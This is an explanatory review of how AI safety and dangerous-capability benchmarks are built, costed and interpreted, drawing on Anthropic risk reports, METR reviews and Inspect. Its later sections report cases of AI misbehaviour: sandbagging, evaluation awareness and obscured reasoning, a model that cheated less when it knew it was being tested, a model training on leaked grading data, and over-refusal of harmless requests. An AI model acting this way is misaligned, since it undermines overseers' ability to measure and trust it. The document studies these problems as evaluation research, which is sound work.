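*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and compares them with the way engineers assess risk. It classes 170 (81%) as testing only risks that their designers already understood, typically with fixed prompts, and only two as looking for dangers nobody had anticipated.

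Engineers usually consider both how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. But 166 of the benchmarks (79%) relied mainly or only on the share of responses that passed or failed, which can count an insult the same as a working bomb recipe. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

Yu and colleagues also object to treating a refusal rate as a measure of harm. They suggest at least adjusting it for how often people make each kind of request:

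estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

In one test, Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. In a large collection of real conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of queries and hateful ones 0.14%. Multiplying each share by the model's failure rate gives about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate. Failures on hateful requests would therefore be about six times as common, although the two refusal rates are similar.

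The adjustment works better for everyday harms than for catastrophes. Requests for help with a biological weapon are so rare in ordinary chat logs that the formula would put the risk near zero, although a single success could be disastrous. Yu and colleagues would add a weight for severity, but the result then depends heavily on the weight chosen.

Anthropic raised related problems in November 2026 in *Building strong safety evaluations*, which is about a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm rather than its abilities. A high refusal rate can be a misleading measure even of that tendency, because a model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score for refusals but leaves a person in crisis without help. On sensitive subjects, the company wrote, "an appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

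Anthropic wants testers to measure how often models refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In Desai and colleagues' data, models that refused more harmful requests tended to accept fewer harmless ones. A developer that reports only refusals of harmful requests can improve that score by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds.

The other main complaint is about tests that use a single prompt. Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a recently widowed relative a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the conversation as a whole can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic's remedy is to have a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

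There is some evidence that single-turn safety tests can miss how models behave in longer conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), open-source models gave safe responses 85% to 100% of the time on the first turn, but those rates did not reliably predict their behavior later in long conversations. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much smaller difference. It used AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful jobs, and found that the refusal rates of eight models differed by 6.3 percentage points on average between the single-turn and multi-turn versions. Four models refused more in the multi-turn version and four refused less.

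The two results are compatible. The long conversations kept up adversarial pressure on the model, while the AgentHarm comparison followed agents using tools to complete a job. The AgentHarm versions also differed in their prompts and tools, so the comparison wasn't controlled. Longer tests are probably worth the extra cost when the concern is that a user could gradually wear the model down, but this is less clear when the harmful request is plain from the start.

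### What better practice can fix

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, accepts most of the standard criticisms. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. He makes this case in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, where he asks why benchmarks drove so much progress despite their faults.

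He answers that model rankings stay reliable even when scores don't. Models that did better on ImageNet, a public set of labelled photographs, also did better elsewhere. This was true even though researchers competed on ImageNet for years in the 2010s, which according to the textbook should have ruined it as a test. Researchers also built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

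Hardt thinks language models have weakened this result, because nobody outside the developer knows what a model trained on. A worse model may rank higher because it had more practice on similar questions. He proposes equalizing practice by training every model on the same task-specific data before the test. He also warns that when a ranking combines many tasks, adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order at the top.

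A test can still rank language models usefully when its scores are inaccurate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, but models that scored better on the tests still tended to behave better in real use.

This defence helps a buyer more than a safety team. Someone choosing between two coding models needs to know which is better, but a developer with a capability threshold needs to know whether a model has passed it, and a reliable ranking doesn't show that. A new model could be a better hacker than the last while both are below the threshold or both above it. Hardt's remedy for unequal practice also poses a problem here, because it requires testers to train the model, and training it on dangerous tasks could make it more dangerous.

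Faulty answer keys are the easiest of these problems to fix, though one round of checking isn't enough. Three experts checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified, a corrected version of SWE-bench, but at least 16% of it was still faulty. Repeated audits are becoming cheaper because AI agents can do much of the work. On SWE-bench Pro, agents found somewhat fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, but they flagged no task that the engineers mostly considered sound. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard be published with an audit trail that includes checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaner subset of questions. This would have exposed much of the trouble with SWE-bench Verified sooner.

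Private questions stop direct leaks, but they don't stop a developer from training on close imitations, as ARC Prize suspects happened with its puzzles. Cheating is even harder to prevent, because the models looking for loopholes keep improving. Testers can seal off the environment and read what the model did, but they will probably miss some cheating. AI judges can help with the reading, but Anthropic cautions that a judge may mark a response as safe because it includes a warning, even when harmful information follows. Hardt adds that when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, the best statistical correction for the judge's errors helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would.

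To help improve construct validity, Bean and colleagues recommend practices including defining the ability precisely, choosing representative tasks and studying the errors. For ordinary abilities, researchers can also check the score against real-world results, such as whether a project's maintainers accept the model's code. No such results exist for tests of whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and collecting them would be too dangerous.

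## Why a test result may not settle whether a model is dangerous

Most testers check for dangerous abilities with easy stand-in tasks, such as biology questions. Failing these tasks is good evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability. When models start passing them, testers lose that evidence of safety without gaining much evidence of danger.

### How much a pass or a fail tells you

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows roughly how large the difference is. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. They give it a hard task that a dangerous model would pass 70% of the time and a harmless one 5% of the time. Then

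P(dangerous | pass) = (0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 61%

P(dangerous | fail) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3%

Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. Seventy of the dangerous models and 45 of the harmless ones would pass, so 70 of the 115 that pass would be dangerous. Of the 885 that fail, 30 would be dangerous. Neither result settles whether a model is dangerous. After a pass, there is still a 39% chance that locking the model down would be unnecessary. After a fail, there is still a 3% chance that the model is dangerous, which is a lot if the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands.

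The table repeats the sum for other tests, always starting from 10%.

| Hypothetical test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, well run | 70% | 5% | 3% | 61% |
| Hard task, weak elicitation | 35% | 5% | 7% | 44% |
| Hard task, dangerous models hold back | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Easy task | 99% | 60% | 0.3% | 15% |
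| Easy task, once nearly every model passes | 99% | 95% | 2% | 10% |

The easy task is very useful as long as models fail it, because a fail cuts the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 0.3%. A pass only raises it to 15%. Once harmless models also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the estimate at 10%.

A test's power, its chance of detecting a real danger, is the share of dangerous models that pass. If weak elicitation halves the power of the hard task, a model that fails still has a 7% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models hold back so much that they pass no more often than harmless ones, the result gives no information about whether a model is dangerous.

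Running more tests helps only if their errors have different causes. Two independent failures by the model on the well-run hard task would lower the chance that it is dangerous to about 1%. If the same poor scaffold caused both failures, the second adds very little evidence.

### Why a dangerous model might fail

Anthropic's figures show how much elicitation can matter. One of its AI research tasks asks a model to make low-level code run faster. The company equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Changing the scaffold, the software around the model, moved its result from just below the eight-hour mark to well above the 40-hour mark. Users can also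 improve a scaffold after a model's release, so testers have to allow for tools that don't exist yet.

A small computing budget has the same effect. Anthropic found that its test software had been limiting models to 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of context, even when they could handle a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and its earlier conclusions held. Anthropic has also limited models deliberately. In a test of designing genetic sequences, it gave them a million tokens and two hours of tool use. The time limit reasonably matched the two to three hours allowed to human participants, but someone trying to cause harm could let a model run for weeks.

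Developers take steps to make their tests more likely to detect dangerous abilities. Anthropic runs many of its tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the safeguards that cause refusals, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for inability. For automated biology tests, it also uses the best score among several versions of the model saved during training.

Neither step deals with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for sandbagging by having another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests and flag refusals, deliberate mistakes and any sign that Opus 4.6 had considered either. A researcher then reviewed suspicious cases. This method works best when the model being tested writes out its intentions.

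Anthropic staff, under time pressure, had also used Opus 4.6 to debug its own tests and analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a model with goals its makers didn't intend could use such access to distort the measurement. It considered the risk insignificant here, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had coherent goals of that kind.

To sandbag only in tests, a model has to recognise when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Wiblin (2026), in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, says that Mythos Preview recognises when it is being tested and can obscure its reasoning, and argues that its alignment results therefore can't be taken at face value. Alignment tests measure how a model is inclined to behave, so evaluation awareness can distort their results directly. It is less of a problem for capability tests, because it lowers a score only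 if the model also has some reason to do badly.

A model can behave differently when it is being tested, as an experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, and it cheated on impossible coding tasks, as intended. When the researchers presented the same tasks as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less and often reasoned that the evaluators wanted it not to cheat. Before this training, the framing barely affected its behaviour. Since Anthropic created the habit on purpose, the experiment shows that a model can learn to behave better for testers, but not how often released models do so.

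In the same report, Anthropic argued that its current models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, because they do badly on tests of hidden reasoning and disguised action. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now, but objects that a model good at hiding things could also hide that skill. Anthropic conceded that if it is wrong about covert abilities, many of its other safety claims fail too.

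A model can also pass a test without showing the ability being tested. During a test of AI research, Mythos Preview found the data used to grade a forecasting task and trained its forecasting program on it. Anthropic checked the transcripts and threw out such runs. If it had missed them, the model would have passed. In the hypothetical hard task, if 20% of harmless models passed instead of 5%, the chance that a model that passed is dangerous would fall from 61% to 28%.

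### The survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that a new model, Opus 4.6, had reached the company's danger threshold for AI research. At the time, a model reached that threshold if it could take over the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The tests were a set of research tasks, each with a cut-off score, and a model that stayed below the cut-offs was clearly short of the threshold. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the cut-offs. It had also saturated the company's hacking tests.

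So Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could do the entry-level job, even with the better scaffolds expected soon.

METR reviewed this argument as it appeared in Anthropic's February Risk Report, and had access to the survey questions. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the most reassuring answer available to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level colleague within three months would have given the same answer as one who thought there was no chance, so the risk could have been high even if every respondent had chosen that answer.

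The survey wasn't unanimous at first, since five of the 16 respondents gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted only those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it only had summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey would help decide whether the model needed the next safety level, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

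METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field during months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. However, evidence from public use is not yet available when a developer first decides whether to release a model.

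METR also found that even a perfect survey could have missed a danger, because AI could speed up research dramatically without completely replacing any researcher. Progress might still become dangerously fast if models did all the coding, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

The survey had less practical effect than this suggests. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a level of security it already had and a report making the case that it had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals. It had already promised such a report for every model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on a subjective judgement about ability. It published the report for Opus 4.6 that month.

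### From thresholds to overall risk

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released later in February, applied much the same thinking more widely. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic could learn more from slower studies, but more powerful models were available by the time those studies finished.

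The policy still requires Anthropic to address whether a model has crossed certain capability thresholds, but Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will decide this. Instead, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that a given catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. The AI research threshold has also changed, and a model now meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

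Anthropic's main documents are now its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The first appeared in February. Each report covers all the company's current models and considers together what they can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place. When a significantly more capable model appears between reports, Anthropic has to explain how it affects the assessment. Even if a model crosses a threshold, the overall risk may still be low, provided the safeguards work.

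In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get a system card under the new policy. It beat nearly all the cut-offs on the research tasks, but Anthropic did not use those results in its decision. In a new survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on scaffolds. These results were less reassuring than those of the last survey. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but it did not do so this time.

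Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold mainly on the basis of everyday experience using it. The executive responsible for the policy concluded, from talking to staff and watching their work, that the model wasn't close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, because the model did so well on anything defined clearly enough to be a formal test.

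Anthropic also tried a new way to rule out the danger. If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster than before, so a steady rate of improvement would be reassuring. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one score per model and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as high, depending on the date used to separate the two periods. This result couldn't rule out the danger, so Anthropic had to argue that human researchers were behind the gains. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the people involved, but it couldn't publish the details.

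Part of the uncertainty came from a shortage of hard tests. Most of the benchmarks in the calculation were too easy for Mythos Preview, so only a few helped to estimate its score precisely. Anthropic called the supply of benchmarks for the most capable models "still a bottleneck".

Later system cards used different kinds of argument, depending on what was available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concluded that overall the model did not exceed the abilities of the company's most capable one. This comparison is a sensible way to save effort, but it carries over any mistake in the judgement about the stronger model. In June, Anthropic called one judgement about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic could still rule out some dangers. When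 it tested Claude Opus 5 in July, even the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run an influence campaign by itself.

### The August Risk Report

By August the problem also affected a model that Anthropic called Model 2, which the company was already using heavily for its own work but did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

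Anthropic had built a harder test to replace earlier ones. It took problems that its staff had solved, removed those that Mythos Preview could diagnose reliably, and measured how many of the rest a model could trace to their cause. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test can therefore be used for now to rule out that a model has this ability, but not once a model reaches 85%.

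For misalignment, the danger that a model itself acts against its makers' intentions, the August report contains a longer argument. It breaks the risk into three kinds of misalignment: the kind Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. The overall risk is then

risk = Σ (chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated)

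with the sum running over the three kinds. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as a piece of accounting but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. The main claims are verbal, such as that unknown widespread misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic thought these claims likely still supported an overall rating of "very low", but chose "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents and its greater uncertainty.

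### Verdicts without a stated bar

Mowshowitz's main complaint about the rating is that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. He read the same 186 pages and leaned towards "medium". Without strict definitions, nobody can show that either he or Anthropic is wrong. Under the old scheme, an outsider could at least ask whether a score was above a published cut-off.

Vague terms also make it easier for a company to reach the verdict it wants. If-then commitments were meant to settle the response before anyone had a model waiting for release. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle. He now expects developers to change a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would rather they honoured it anyway and accepted the downsides.

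Going back to the old cut-offs wouldn't restore what they once provided. Opus 4.6 had reached them, and that gave little evidence of whether it could do a researcher's job. Even Mowshowitz, who wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the system had broken down, thought Anthropic was right to release the model with the protections it had, and considered other companies' systems worse.

Overall risk assessment also covers things that no capability test can detect. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. According to the August report, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. No test of the models' knowledge of biology would have revealed this. In the August report, Anthropic also raised its February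 verdict on the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". This public correction is a point in favour of regular reports, but it also means that the first verdict was too favourable and stood for six months. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, now thinks they are valuable because they disclose so much that Anthropic could have withheld.

Better surveys could remove some of the vagueness. METR suggested that future surveys include an answer such as "Very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%, or let employees write in any percentage. It also asked for larger samples and neutral wording. These changes would give a judgment of "very low" a definite basis, though METR doubts, based on its own research, that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

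Even with better surveys, Anthropic would still be deciding whether its own safety argument was strong enough. The company acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties oversee all the leading developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate.

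## How a dangerous-capability test is built and what it costs

Hard tests of dangerous abilities are scarce partly because building one takes months of specialist work. Builders start from a threat, find the step that holds attackers back, and write tasks that require a model to get past it. They then set up a safe place to run the tasks, time people doing them, run the model, mark its work, decide what score would be alarming, and publish the result. A mistake at any stage can make the score misleading.

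### From a threat to a task

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the early steps in building a hacking test. The researchers started with more than 12,000 records of attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, plus databases of past break-ins. From these they chose seven kinds of attack, including phishing and malware, that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to become easier with AI.

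Cybercrime happens every day, so people building tests for it can study real cases. Nobody has thousands of cases of AI-assisted bioterrorism to study, so builders of biological tests have to rely on experts' ideas of how an attack might happen. If the experts overlook a route, the test will miss it too.

The next step is to divide each attack into stages and find the bottleneck, the stage that requires the most time, money or skill. Suppose an attack takes 100 days of expert work, including 70 to find an unknown flaw in the target's software and 5 to write convincing emails. A model that writes the emails instantly saves the attacker 5 days, but one that halves the time spent searching for the flaw saves 35, so the search is the better thing to test.

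Rodriguez and colleagues estimated these costs from the security firm Mandiant's records of real attacks and a survey of experts. They acknowledge that such estimates are subjective. If the builders pick the wrong bottleneck, they measure a skill attackers already have plenty of. The team also found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and often neglected other stages of an attack where models showed promise, such as researching a target and avoiding detection.

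The builders then need tasks that a model can complete only by getting past the bottleneck. DeepMind used 50 unpublished hacking challenges from an outside company, Pattern Labs. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved six of the ten easiest and five of the other 40, which left plenty of room for better models to score higher.

Task writers can also get the answers wrong. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, the research engineer Florian Brand says that test builders went from recruiting undergraduates to PhD students to leading experts, and that models have repeatedly been right where the expert was wrong. Someone at least as skilled as the task's writer therefore needs to check a hard task, which adds to the cost.

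### The test environment and Inspect

An agent needs a computer to work on, and a hacking agent also needs something to attack. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend realistic networks with security controls, messy data and simulated users. Without these features the task can be too easy, but they also make the environment more likely to break. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that environment faults, which can make a capable model look weak, affected about 40% of runs on two agent benchmarks.

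Much of the software is the same for every test, so the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released its own, called Inspect, as a free open-source framework in May 2024. As the documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* explains, each test has three parts:

- The dataset holds the tasks and the correct answers or marking guidance.
- The solver produces the model's answer. It can be a single question to the model or a whole agent working over many steps.
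- The scorer marks the answer.

One example in the documentation is a hacking exercise in which the model has to find a "flag", a piece of text hidden on a computer. The solver is an agent that has a command line and can submit up to three answers. The scorer checks whether an answer contains the flag. The exercise runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that keeps the model's commands away from the tester's own machine. The tester can limit messages, tokens, time and cost. The whole program is about twenty lines long.

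Because the parts are separate, a tester can run the same tasks on models from more than 20 providers, or replace the agent with a better one, without rewriting the test. UK AISI also built in a mode that lets people attempt the computing tasks, which makes it easier to compare people with models under the same conditions.

Other testers have adopted Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, published in June 2026, Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect. The playbook covers the supporting systems Inspect needs, such as those for containing untrusted code and controlling what researchers spend on models.

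Inspect makes a test easier to run and repeat, but it can't make a badly chosen task informative. Testers also have to check the settings, because one of the standard scorers uses a model to judge free-text answers, and by default that model is the one being tested. This is fine for a trial run, but the resulting scores are a poor basis for a safety decision.

### Timing people on the same tasks

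METR's human baselines took a lot of effort to collect. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR used attempts by professionals working in the same environment as the AI agents. It recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. About 460 attempts yielded 286 usable results after METR discarded those that failed, broke the rules or involved tasks outside the study.

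Estimating a task's length from only successful attempts can make it look shorter than it is. Suppose two people finish in 4 and 9 hours and a third gives up after 20. METR averages times with the geometric mean, so it would record √(4 × 9) = 6 hours and exclude the third person's 20 hours.

The longest tasks often have no measured human baseline. When METR (2026) expanded its tests in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The comparison with people is therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, which matter most for judging whether a strong model is dangerous.

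### Running the model and marking its work

A poor scaffold can hide most of what a model can do. Researchers at Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for AI agents, first ran Claude Opus 4.5 with their own scaffold on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. The model did far better with a scaffold that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. After correcting some marking errors by hand, the researchers declared the benchmark solved.

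The score also depends on how much the testers spend. METR (2026) notes that most evaluations report a score at one fixed level of spending. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used Inspect to set a spending limit for security agents and then worked out how often they would have succeeded at each lower limit. If the success rate is still rising at the spending limit, the final score is a poor measure of the most the model could do.

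Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. Hugging Face reports that on one web-browsing benchmark, one agent scored 40% at a cost of $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171. Testers who want to measure a model's best performance have to try several set-ups, not just the most expensive one.

Marking can be too generous or too harsh. In the original version of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. METR found in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents' results fell substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of by an automatic rule. Pass-or-fail marking is too harsh on long tasks, because an agent that gets nine-tenths of the way scores the same as one that never starts.

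Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow, and the right number depends on the threat. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in eight is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed benefits from the 57%. For one who gets caught after the first failure, the 10% matters more.

### Setting the threshold and reporting the result

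For hacking, Open Philanthropy wanted scores tied to what particular kinds of attacker can do. Rodriguez and colleagues propose scoring how much a model reduces the cost of an attack. Either is more useful than a bare percentage, but neither establishes what score is too dangerous, which Open Philanthropy listed as an open research question in its 2025 call. Test builders can at least choose that threshold before they see the results, when nobody yet has a reason to move it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls for testers to publish an analysis plan before they use the test.

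Readers of a report need enough detail to judge the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for reports to give the number of people in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. If there was no human baseline, the report should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. The developers gave many of the details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports. Developers have good reason to keep dangerous biology secret, but this is not a reason to withhold the number of people in a baseline.

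### What Open Philanthropy asked for

Open Philanthropy published its first list of design criteria in November 2023, in a call for benchmarks of AI agents. It wanted tests that would alarm sceptics if models did well and reassure experts worried about AI if models did badly. Results on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of maths problems, could hardly settle the disagreement between these groups, because both had made the same forecasts for those benchmarks in a 2022 forecasting tournament.

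The call gave priority to three properties, which it named the "three Cs".

For construct validity, the funder preferred tasks from real professions, because it wanted to know how much agents would soon affect the real world. It held tests based on games to a higher standard, because people draw very different conclusions from a model's skill at chess.

At least the hardest tasks should be so consequential that most researchers would agree a model able to do them would transform the economy or pose a serious risk. The call's example was Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to have an AI make a million dollars. In practice, the funder would accept tasks that take a typical expert a few hours or more.

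A test should have **a continuous scale**, with scores that rise gradually as models improve, so that people get some warning. Scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50%, and Open Philanthropy said it wasn't sure how to prevent this. It suggested mixing easy and hard tasks and giving partial credit. For instance, an expert could rate how close the agent came to completing a task, or the testers could count how often a person had to help.

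By February 2025 some of the tests it had funded were close to saturation, and Open Philanthropy asked for something harder and narrower.

| | 2023 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Large effects on the real world, including on jobs | Abilities directly relevant to a global catastrophe |
| What is tested | Agents | Agents |
| Hardest tasks | A few hours or more for a typical expert | Challenging for world-class experts, likely taking days or more |
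| Private test questions | Not one of the three priorities | Required |
| Partial credit | Part of the third priority | A bonus |

The funder limited its support to tests of AI agents because it thought most catastrophic risks would come from systems that can act by themselves. It most wanted tests of AI research, adapting to unfamiliar opponents, escaping human oversight and hacking. It asked for harder tests because models were improving quickly. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, had already risen from under 2% at release to 25%. Private questions were meant to limit contamination, and the funder wanted builders to compare scores on the private and public ones. It also required them to document the model, scaffold and prompts they used. Compatibility with Inspect was another bonus.

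Realistic, difficult tasks are expensive, so a builder can afford fewer of them. In its 2023 call, Open Philanthropy was willing to accept a benchmark with only ten or twenty. If a model passes half of 20 tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or 11 percentage points, and the 95% range runs from about 28% to 72%. With 812 tasks, as in a web-browsing benchmark that the call mentions, the range would be about 47% to 53%. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this "fundamental tension" and chose the harder tasks. That choice is reasonable if a single success would be alarming, but so few tasks can't reveal small differences between models.

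A test with only very hard tasks also gives little sign that a model is getting close to succeeding. If every task would take a leading expert several days, models may all score zero and then improve suddenly. Adding the intermediate steps as separate tasks gives earlier warning, but it can also reveal the plan to the model. The 2025 call therefore said that a high score should require the model to work out the steps and connect them without help. Making partial credit optional was probably a mistake for tests meant to warn people in advance.

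Another risk is that developers will train on whatever the test measures. Brand says industry normally uses evaluations this way, by building a test of some kind of work, seeing how models do, and then training them to do better. In 2023, Open Philanthropy considered whether its benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI and decided that the benefits outweighed this risk. In 2025, it asked for research on how to publish results without turning dangerous abilities into targets.

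### The price of a test

A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, estimated the cost of human baselines for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. With two successful attempts per task, that comes to

50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours

and the researcher thought it would easily cost more than a million dollars, before anyone had paid for the tasks themselves. By comparison, the researcher put the price of GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, at about $100,000, which many academics found shocking in 2024.

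A million dollars for 3,200 hours is about $310 an hour. METR pays at least $50 an hour, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and at that rate the bill would be only $160,000. A million dollars is still plausible. If a third of attempts failed but took as long as the successful ones, METR would have to pay for 4,800 hours, which would cost $960,000 with specialists at $200 an hour. The estimate depends heavily on how rare the necessary skills are, so it fits a test of advanced hacking or AI research better than one of ordinary programming.

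METR's earlier spending was much lower. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said the baselines cost more than $150,000, and that METR also spent money on rewards for task writers and on infrastructure. That suite had 170 tasks, but most were far shorter than 32 hours.

Running a finished test costs less than building it, but the cost recurs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), the paper behind Princeton's HAL, reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. Harder tasks cost far more. Hugging Face calculates that testing one agent on PaperBench, where it must replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. Repeating every HAL run eight times to measure the agents' reliability would raise HAL's total to about $320,000.

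Developers also test a model many times while building it. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars and notes that a development cycle can involve dozens of passes. For question-and-answer tests, researchers have cut the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 200 by using a well-chosen sample of the questions, and the rankings stayed nearly the same. For tests of agents, Hugging Face found reductions by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

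If a test costs $1 million to build and $10,000 to run, running it 100 times costs as much as building it. A large AI company can afford both. For a university group that gets the test free, the cost of running it may be the main obstacle, especially if the group wants to repeat it enough times to trust the result.

Money doesn't remove the delay either. Twenty specialists working 32 hours a week could finish 3,200 hours of baselines in five weeks. If they had other jobs and could spare only eight hours a week, they would need 20 weeks. Lee expects METR to struggle to find experienced programmers for tasks that last several weeks, because many would have to leave their jobs. The builders also need time to write and check the tasks.

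Meanwhile, the models keep improving. In January 2026, METR expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the suite was nearly saturated.

### A model of how tests wear out

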